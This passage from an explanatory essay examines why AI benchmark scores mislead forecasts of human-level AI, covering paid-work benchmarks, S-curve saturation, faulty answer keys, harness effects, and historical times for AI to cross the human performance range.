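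Keeping only the questions that current models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and current models fail all 50 of these and 190 of the other 950. The finished test has 240 questions, and 21% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the original pool. This effect may help explain why so many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 failed turned out to be unfair.

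Forecasters will put human-level AI too far away if they rely on the low first score on a benchmark, and too near if they extend the fast rise that follows. ARC-AGI tasks are chosen to be easy for people as well as hard for AI, so the gap between human and AI scores will be larger than on tasks picked at random and shouldn't be used to judge AI in general.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

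Two large tests of paid work published in October 2025 gave very different impressions of how close AI was to human workers. The best system produced work at least as good as a professional's almost half the time in one test, but on only one project in 40 in the other.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of office work. OpenAI picked 44 highly paid occupations from nine sectors that each produce over 5% of American GDP. In each occupation, at least 60% of the tasks can be done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as making a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's version with a professional's, with neither labelled. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time.

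*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on complete projects that freelancers had already done, including product designs, animated videos, architectural plans, games and sound editing. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

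| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Single pieces of office work | Complete freelance projects |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Human working time | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Who grades | Experts in the occupation, blind to the source | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | About 11 minutes |
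| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Many GDPval tasks are shorter than the average. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks, and the typical task comes with a single reference file.

GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects, Grok 4 2.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. In late 2025, someone could reasonably have concluded from GDPval alone that AI was close to matching professionals, or from the Remote Labor Index alone that it had hardly started to.

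Part of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues include a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, where the agents were weak, and relatively little writing and programming, where they were strong. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and simple data charts. The failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

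The grading method also affects what a score shows. In GDPval, an expert picks the better of two pieces of work, and both may be mediocre. On a freelance project, a single missing component can lead the client to reject everything. GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and the comparison wasn't completely blind, since Grok's output sometimes included its name. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when nearly every answer is "no".

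Because GDPval counts ties as successes, a model also needs to score a little above 50% to match the professionals. If experts call 10% of comparisons a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%. A model that scores 50% is therefore still slightly behind.

AI has improved quickly on the freelance projects since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8% by July 2026. Fable 5's score amounts to 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for Manus. Some of this gain came from a better harness. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work before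 submission. These conditions are closer to how a business would use the model, but they make the 2025 and 2026 scores hard to compare.

Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out work that depends on company software, unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve a team or a conversation with the client, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score could still be worse than people at these. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high scores wouldn't mean that AI can take over entire digital professions. Both tests make AI that can do whole occupations look nearer than it is, but the Remote Labor Index makes AI that can produce ordinary office documents look further away than it is, because so few of its projects involve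 such documents.

### One weak ability can be enough

The different results make more sense if we think of a job as a combination of abilities. Suppose a job requires ten abilities, and people score 90 on a test of each. A machine scores 99 on nine of the tests and 20 on the tenth. Its average is 91.1, so it appears above the human line on a chart of averages. But it can't do the job, because the job requires all ten abilities.

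Suppose the developers then fix the weak ability, and its score goes from 20 to 90. The average rises by only 7 points, to 98.1, but the machine can suddenly do the whole job. Someone who followed the average would have expected human-level AI too early, and then had little warning when it arrived.

An employer can use a machine that does nine-tenths of a job well if a person can take over the rest. The savings depend on whether the job can be divided this way. A bookkeeper can check figures that a machine has entered, but it's hard to see how a person could supply only the sense of timing in an animated film.

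Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence. In the freelance projects, the tasks that models fail aren't always the ones people find hard. Current models finish some digital art and programming tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or play-test a fast game, both of which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Partial credit hides the weak spots, as an average does. *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of 122 long professional tasks, reports both a score and a pass rate for each model. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with a score of 77.4%, but it passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The score appears to include credit for unfinished work. It is useful for measuring progress, but the pass rate matters more to an employer who needs finished work.

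Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A month later it tested six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, but its tests, unlike most benchmarks, required the models to gather the context for themselves.

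### A trial with experienced programmers

Another way to find out what a score means for real work is to give people the AI and time them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes such a trial, run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

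The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The result surprised many people because models already looked good at programming. The AI Index put them at about 60% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified in 2024. But a fix only has to pass the tests to count on SWE-bench. The programmers in the trial also had to follow their project's conventions for style and documentation, and they knew the code so well that checking the AI's suggestions could take longer than writing the code themselves.

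METR repeated the experiment with later tools and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. The estimates were probably also too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they thought it would help most.

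The two trials show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how much time AI saves an expert. They can't show whether AI matches a programmer, because neither measured how well it works alone. The first result was out of date within about a year, and anyone who still used it to predict the effect of newer tools would have underestimated how useful they were.

### What scores still tell us

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single common factor explains much of the difference between models. Mitchell's claim that benchmark performance rarely predicts what an AI system can do in the real world is therefore too strong. Even a badly flawed benchmark can put models in the right order. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.5 was behind both. The three models finished in the same order on the Remote Labor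 Index, whose projects have little to do with repairing Python code. Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 20 of those projects and GPT-5.5 on 15, so their order could be luck, but Fable 5's lead is large.

Brand and Burnham likewise expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on tests of paid work, though they don't think the tests can show that AI can replace a profession. Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally did better than older ones when evaluators compared their projects directly, although all the models failed almost every project.

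Scores on different tests can rise together even if the abilities they measure don't depend on one another. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, for example, because they are usually older. Similarly, a new AI model usually has more computing power and better training than the last one, which raises most of its scores at once. This is a good reason to expect the next model to be better at most things, but a model that matches human performance on one test may not match it on another.

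Fable 5 came first on both SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, but it scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Its lead in programming would have been a fair reason to expect it to complete the most freelance projects too, but only testing it on those projects could show that it would complete about one in six.

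## Saturation and the shape of benchmark curves

Benchmark scores on a percentage scale can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a system that improves at a steady pace gains points slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, tracing an S-shaped curve. Forecasters who extend the curve by eye usually assume that next year will add about as many points as last year, which can't continue for long.

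The simplest formula for such a curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the system's ability relative to the difficulty of the test, and e is a constant of about 2.72. At x = 0 the system gets half the questions right. Every increase of 1 in x multiplies the number of right answers per wrong answer by 2.72, so the score at x = 1 is 73%. Suppose a system starts at −4 and improves by 2 a year:

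| Time | Ability (x) | Score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 6 months | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 1 year | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 18 months | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 2 years | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 2½ years | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 3 years | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3½ years | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 years | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

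A forecaster who has only the first two scores and draws a straight line through them will expect a gain of 5.9 points a year. If people score 60% on the test, the line reaches that score about 9.4 years after the second score, but the curve reaches it in about 1.7 years. The system's ability doesn't start improving faster. Its early scores hardly moved because almost all the questions were still too hard for it.

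Extending a straight line from the middle of the curve can make human-level AI seem closer than it is. A line through the scores at 18 months and two years rises 46 points a year. If people score 98%, the line reaches that score about a year after the two-year mark, while the curve takes almost two years.

Near the top, equal gains in ability add fewer and fewer points. As x goes from 2 to 3 to 4, the score rises from 88% to 95% to 98%, which on a chart could easily look as if progress had nearly stopped. The share of wrong answers shows the progress better, because it more than halves each time, from 12% to 5% to 2%.

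Real benchmarks follow this formula only roughly, since their questions aren't all equally hard. Suppose half the questions are 3 units easier than the average and half are 3 units harder. In the year when ability goes from −1 to 1, the score rises only from 45% to 55%, instead of from 27% to 73%, because the system can already answer most of the easy questions and still can't answer most of the hard ones. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes the same difficulty with a hypothetical jump from 30% to 60% on FrontierMath. The new model might be only a little better than the old one, or far better if earlier models had already solved most of the unexpectedly easy problems.

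### FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6%

The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in 14 months. It began with 50 research-level problems, of which Epoch AI published two and kept 48 private for testing. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the company blog Digital Applied:

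| Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | about 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The scores in the table rise slowly and then steeply, like the start and middle of an S-curve, but the steepest part coincides with a change of test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems, so these scores don't show how much of the jump from 38% to 88% came from better models. Epoch AI had also raised the limit on how much text models could work with tenfold in November 2025, because more and more of them were reaching it before they finished.

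Small chance events matter a lot when scores are close to zero. Grok 4 scored 2% by solving one of the 48 private problems. Server errors and timeouts affected eight of its attempts, and Epoch AI's rules generally counted an interrupted attempt as wrong. GPT-5 Pro set its record of 13% by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. On a test of this size, even fairly large differences can be due to chance. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to some of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the others, but Epoch AI didn't consider the difference statistically significant.

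Near the maximum score, the test can show neither further progress nor remaining weaknesses. A score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. A model that would fail about one in eight similar problems could get that score, and so could one that would almost never fail. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, but however much better they are at mathematics, they can score almost no higher on this test.

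### How a wrong answer key lowers the ceiling

If some of the official answers are wrong, the S-curve levels off below 100%. When a share c of the questions have a sound key and a system can't match the key on the rest, the formula becomes

score = c / (1 + e^(−x))

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct reasoning could never earn credit on those 19 problems, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 62% on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% would then be 24 points below the maximum, rather than the 62 points implied by a maximum of 100%.

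Errors in the answer key hardly affect a weak system, which would have failed those questions anyway. With the ceiling c at 62%, a system at x = −4 loses less than one point, while a system at x = 2 loses 33. The curve therefore flattens early at the top, and a forecaster who expects scores to approach 100% will conclude that AI is slowing down. If the human line is an estimate, rather than the score of people who took the same faulty test, it may lie above the real ceiling, in which case the machine curve will never reach it.

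Epoch AI had already found some of these faults. In January 2026 it discovered that its grading program had rejected correct answers that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave to one Tier 4 problem. It also corrected an error in the wording of a second problem and reran the better models, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that by 11 May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After human checking, the figure rose to 42%.

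The errors also change how we should read an earlier estimate of how many FrontierMath problems AI could solve. Epoch AI had pooled many attempts by different models on the easier tiers and counted the problems solved at least once. GPT-5 solved 46% of them over 32 attempts, including only one that no other run had solved. Epoch AI concluded that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. But the later update corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so at least part of the apparent limit came from errors in the benchmark. Like the faulty tests in SWE-bench, such errors make human-level AI look further away than it is.

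### ARC-AGI-3, from 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, gives a cleaner record because the games stayed the same. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the scoring rules adopted the next month. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through these three scores would have sloped down and never reached the human level. But Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

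The record score rose by about 7 points a month between March and July, and by about 24 points a month after that. Converting the three record scores back into ability with x = ln(score / (1 − score)) gives −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of about one unit a month in both periods. The faster climb in points is therefore roughly what an S-curve would produce without any acceleration in ability. However, three records from two companies can't establish a steady trend, and the flat results in spring suggest that progress came in jumps.

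The rise was also steep because models tended either to fail a game or to play it well. Once a leading model had worked out how a game behaved, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, so its score on that game could go from close to zero to close to full marks in one step. ARC Prize had expected that AI would at first need far more actions than people to solve the games.

#### Two scores on the same day

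Astra's 99.9% score on the same day came from a different harness, so plotting it as a later point on the same curve would be wrong. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
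| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning effort than it did in its best run in the standard harness. The run that produced 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored on a different, standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. Mixing the two harnesses makes AI progress look faster than it is and human-level AI look nearer.

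The standard harness can also make AI look further away by understating what a model can do in the best available setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled in July when the company let it retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. If this vendor's claim about its own product holds up, a model from July could already do nearly everything that made headlines in September.

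The standard figures are the right ones for measuring a trend over time, because each model is tested with the same setup. ARC Prize now publishes both.

### How common saturation is

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. But one very high score doesn't mean a benchmark is saturated. In the standard harness, Astra scored more than 30 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark still distinguished between them very well.

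Akhtar and colleagues measured how bunched the leading scores were on 60 text-based benchmarks. Most of their candidates came from 61 reports in which AI companies described new models between January 2022 and November 2025. For each benchmark they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and estimated how much of the difference could be due to chance:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

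saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here n is the number of questions. The index is 1 when the top five models have identical scores and falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. On a 50-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 90%, the index is 0.88. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

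The count of 29 depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead of n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. If they divided by n, the index for the 50-question test would be 0.40, which they call moderate. When they did this with the real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

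The index also doesn't measure whether the scores are high. If the top five models on a 50-question test scored between 2% and 4%, the index would be 0.95. That would be stagnation, not saturation, but Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, likewise warn that saturation can occur below the top of the scale.

Scores can bunch together even on a scale with no upper limit, such as the ratings on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows Arena's first and tenth models only 26 points apart in the last full week of November 2026, which means voters would prefer the first about 54% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1502, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was rated 1503. Either the newer model is no better at what Arena's voters ask for, or the voters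 can't see the difference.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the features together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is modest, and the trend with age wasn't statistically significant on its own. Developers have had more time to tune models to older tests, and there has been more opportunity for the questions to get into training data, but the study can't show that either caused the higher saturation.

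Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. With the same scores of 95% and 90%, increasing the number of questions from 50 to 5,000 lowers the index from 0.88 to 0.28. A larger test separates similar models better, so the advice to write more questions is sound. But this doesn't mean models will take longer to reach the ceiling of a large test.

Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark made no clear difference:

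- Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. There were only four of them, too few to settle the matter.
- Tests that require a written answer were no more resistant than multiple-choice tests.
- Benchmarks that generate questions from templates didn't differ significantly from the others.
- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the difference.
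- Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for age.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an example. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose suddenly, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a test will stay hard just because models have failed it so far.

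### What happens when a new test replaces the old one

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A forecaster tracking AI over ten years would then need about five successive benchmarks, and the curve would start again near the bottom with each new one.

Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark shows how large the break can be. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model can spend up to $300 per problem and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. If Tier 4 and the Erdős problems were plotted on one curve, the same model's score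 would fall from 97.6% to 3%.

A human baseline makes even less sense for this benchmark, because nobody had solved any of the problems when the researchers chose them. The baseline is therefore zero, and a model passes it with its first proof. The same result can be described as a near-total failure or as superhuman mathematics, and neither description helps predict when AI will be able to do a mathematician's job. Epoch AI made the benchmark to compare models more rigorously than is possible from scattered reports of solved Erdős problems.

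If enough models take both an old test and a new one, researchers can estimate how scores on the two relate and place them on a common scale. Without that overlap, a forecaster has only the end of one curve and the start of another, with no common scale to connect them.

### How well S-curves predict scores

Forecasters can avoid the straight-line mistake by fitting an S-curve to the scores, which has worked reasonably well over short spans. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) by relating scores to the computing power used to train each model, then predicting the scores of models trained with ten times as much. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks in the larger BIG-Bench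 collection. Averages are easier to predict because sudden jumps on different tasks come at different times and partly even out.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best AI agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, the best model's score was 80.9%. The forecast was good for a year ahead, but it was higher than the roughly 84% that a perfect programmer could have scored given the benchmark's faulty tests. Accounting for this lower ceiling might have made it more accurate.

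These successes suggest that benchmark scores can be forecast at least sometimes. But models were already solving a good share of the problems on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, and the method works much less well when scores are close to zero. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. At the pace of the system in the worked example, going from the lower rate to the higher one takes 2.7 years, so even a forecaster who knew the exact shape of the curve and the speed of progress could be years off.

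## Why the gap to human level does not give a date

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, proposed an unusually explicit way to turn the gap between AI and people into a date. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he asked a few people who had been in the field for twenty years how far it had come in that time, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human ability. According to Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, they roughly agreed with his own guess of 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. The rest is one division:

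years for the whole distance = years so far / share covered

If progress over 20 years covered 10% of the way, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace, or another 380 if it covered only 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at that pace, and perhaps many centuries.

He kept asking specialists until 2017. He told them to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

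| Field | Person and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | Over 1,980 |
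| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The result depends heavily on who answers. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by the research group AI Impacts, compares the answers Hanson collected with a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It calculates a median time to human-level AI of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's group and 36 years for the survey. Among survey respondents with less than ten years in their subfield the median was 24 years, and among those with at least twenty it was 142, though only eight respondents were in the second group. This difference could arise if most progress was recent, because newcomers would have seen mainly the fast part. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that Hanson's sample was the people he happened to ask.

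### What the division assumes

Hanson's calculation needs three things to be true:

- Ability lies on one scale, so that "10% of the way" means something.
- AI moves along the scale at a constant rate.
- The forecaster knows where on the scale human level is.

Such long forecasts result mostly from assuming a constant rate of progress. If the share covered instead doubles every five years, a field that has come 10% of the way will finish in about 17 years, not 180. Two-thirds of the respondents in the 2016 survey said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

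A constant rate of progress also has odd implications for computing power. If the computing power available to researchers grows a thousandfold every 20 years, they will have a billion billion times as much after another 120 years, yet a field that started at 10% of the way to human level will be only 70% of the way there. Either computing power hardly matters to AI, or computing power will stop growing, in which case the past rate of progress is a poor guide to the future.

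If language processing had kept advancing at the one percentage point a year implied by Cardie's answer, it would now be about a third of the way to human level. That is hard to believe when models outscore expert validators on graduate-level science questions.

The estimate can also change quickly. In October 2025, about three years after the release of ChatGPT, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If we count ChatGPT's release as zero and completing all the projects as human level, Hanson's division gives 120 years to get from one to the other. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, and the same division gives 23 years. Part of that gain came from a better harness, but no plausible correction for this would return the estimate to 120 years.

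### How long machines took to pass from beginner to champion

Human level on a task is a range, from a weak performer to the best in the world, and AI can take a long time to cross it.

In chess, players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating.

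If these ratings are comparable, programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. From then until 2020 they gained about 47 a year, so their rate of improvement changed little after they passed the best human. But the old ratings are uncertain, and AI Impacts could not find a proper source for the 1957 figure.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts from 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook took the world title. Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after six draws. AI took about 21 years to cross the human range in the computer game StarCraft, according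 to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

Image recognition went very differently. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) sets the bottom of the human range at the median score of five untrained people, who got 81% of the pictures right with five guesses per picture. The top is the score of the better of two trained annotators, who got 94.9% right. Machines passed the untrained people in 2012 and the annotator in 2015.

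| Task | First attempt | Beginner level | Top human level | Years to reach beginner level | Years from beginner to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | About 0 | About 49 |
| Draughts | 1951 | About 1956 | 1994 | 4 to 5 | About 38 |
| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2017 | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 | About 0 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | By 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | Over 14 | 3 |

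Machines can take much more or much less time to cross the range of human performance than they took to reach it. In chess, they took no time to reach the bottom of the range and half a century to cross it. In image recognition, they took over 14 years to reach it and three years to cross it. The time to reach the bottom depends on how hard the task is for a machine to do at all. The time from there to the top depends on how much better the best people are than the worst, and on how fast machines are improving by then.

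The range is wide in chess and Go partly because some people study these games all their lives, while nobody trains for years to label photographs. If somebody did, the top of the ImageNet range would probably be higher and the crossing would take longer. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives examples of wide ranges outside games. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But most well-documented crossings are in board games, so they may not be typical of other work.

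AI can also take a long time to cross the range of human ability but pass through the top of it quickly. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone handicap in its favour, as Scott Alexander recalls in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Anyone relying on the first win against a professional as an early warning would have had at most six months' notice.

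A small gap can take a long time to close. Automated systems for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level but took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. A forecaster who judged by the size of the gap would have predicted human-level diagnosis much too early.

### The village idiot and Einstein

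If the range of human intelligence were tiny compared with the distance AI must cover to reach it, AI would cross that range almost at once. The best-known diagram of this idea is in *My Childhood Role Model* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In everyday life, he writes, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On his wider scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the two people almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that all human brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, so two people differ far less in design than a person and a chimpanzee do. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

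If the picture were right, Alexander writes, AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. He found this convincing until he saw how long computers had taken to cross the human range in chess and other fields.

One of his explanations is that people may be so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gains 4 points a year, it takes 5 years to reach the chimpanzee, 20 more to reach the average person and another 25 to reach Einstein. If Einstein scores 101 instead, as Yudkowsky's picture suggests, the last step takes three months, but everything before it stays the same. We therefore can't learn which scale is right by watching AI progress up to the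 level of an average person.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the argument from similar brains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015). She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A mechanic might fix a slow one in an afternoon, because it is a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Someone building a car from scratch that has just reached crawling speed may have two centuries of engineering ahead. Similarly, people may differ mainly because harmful mutations have damaged the same good design to different degrees. If so, the differences between them would not show how hard it is to design a better mind.

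Her argument doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. If mutations produce a wide spread of ability however hard intelligence is to engineer, the spread isn't evidence for a fast or a slow crossing. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance, though he noted that AI had covered it in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history.

#### Whether one scale exists

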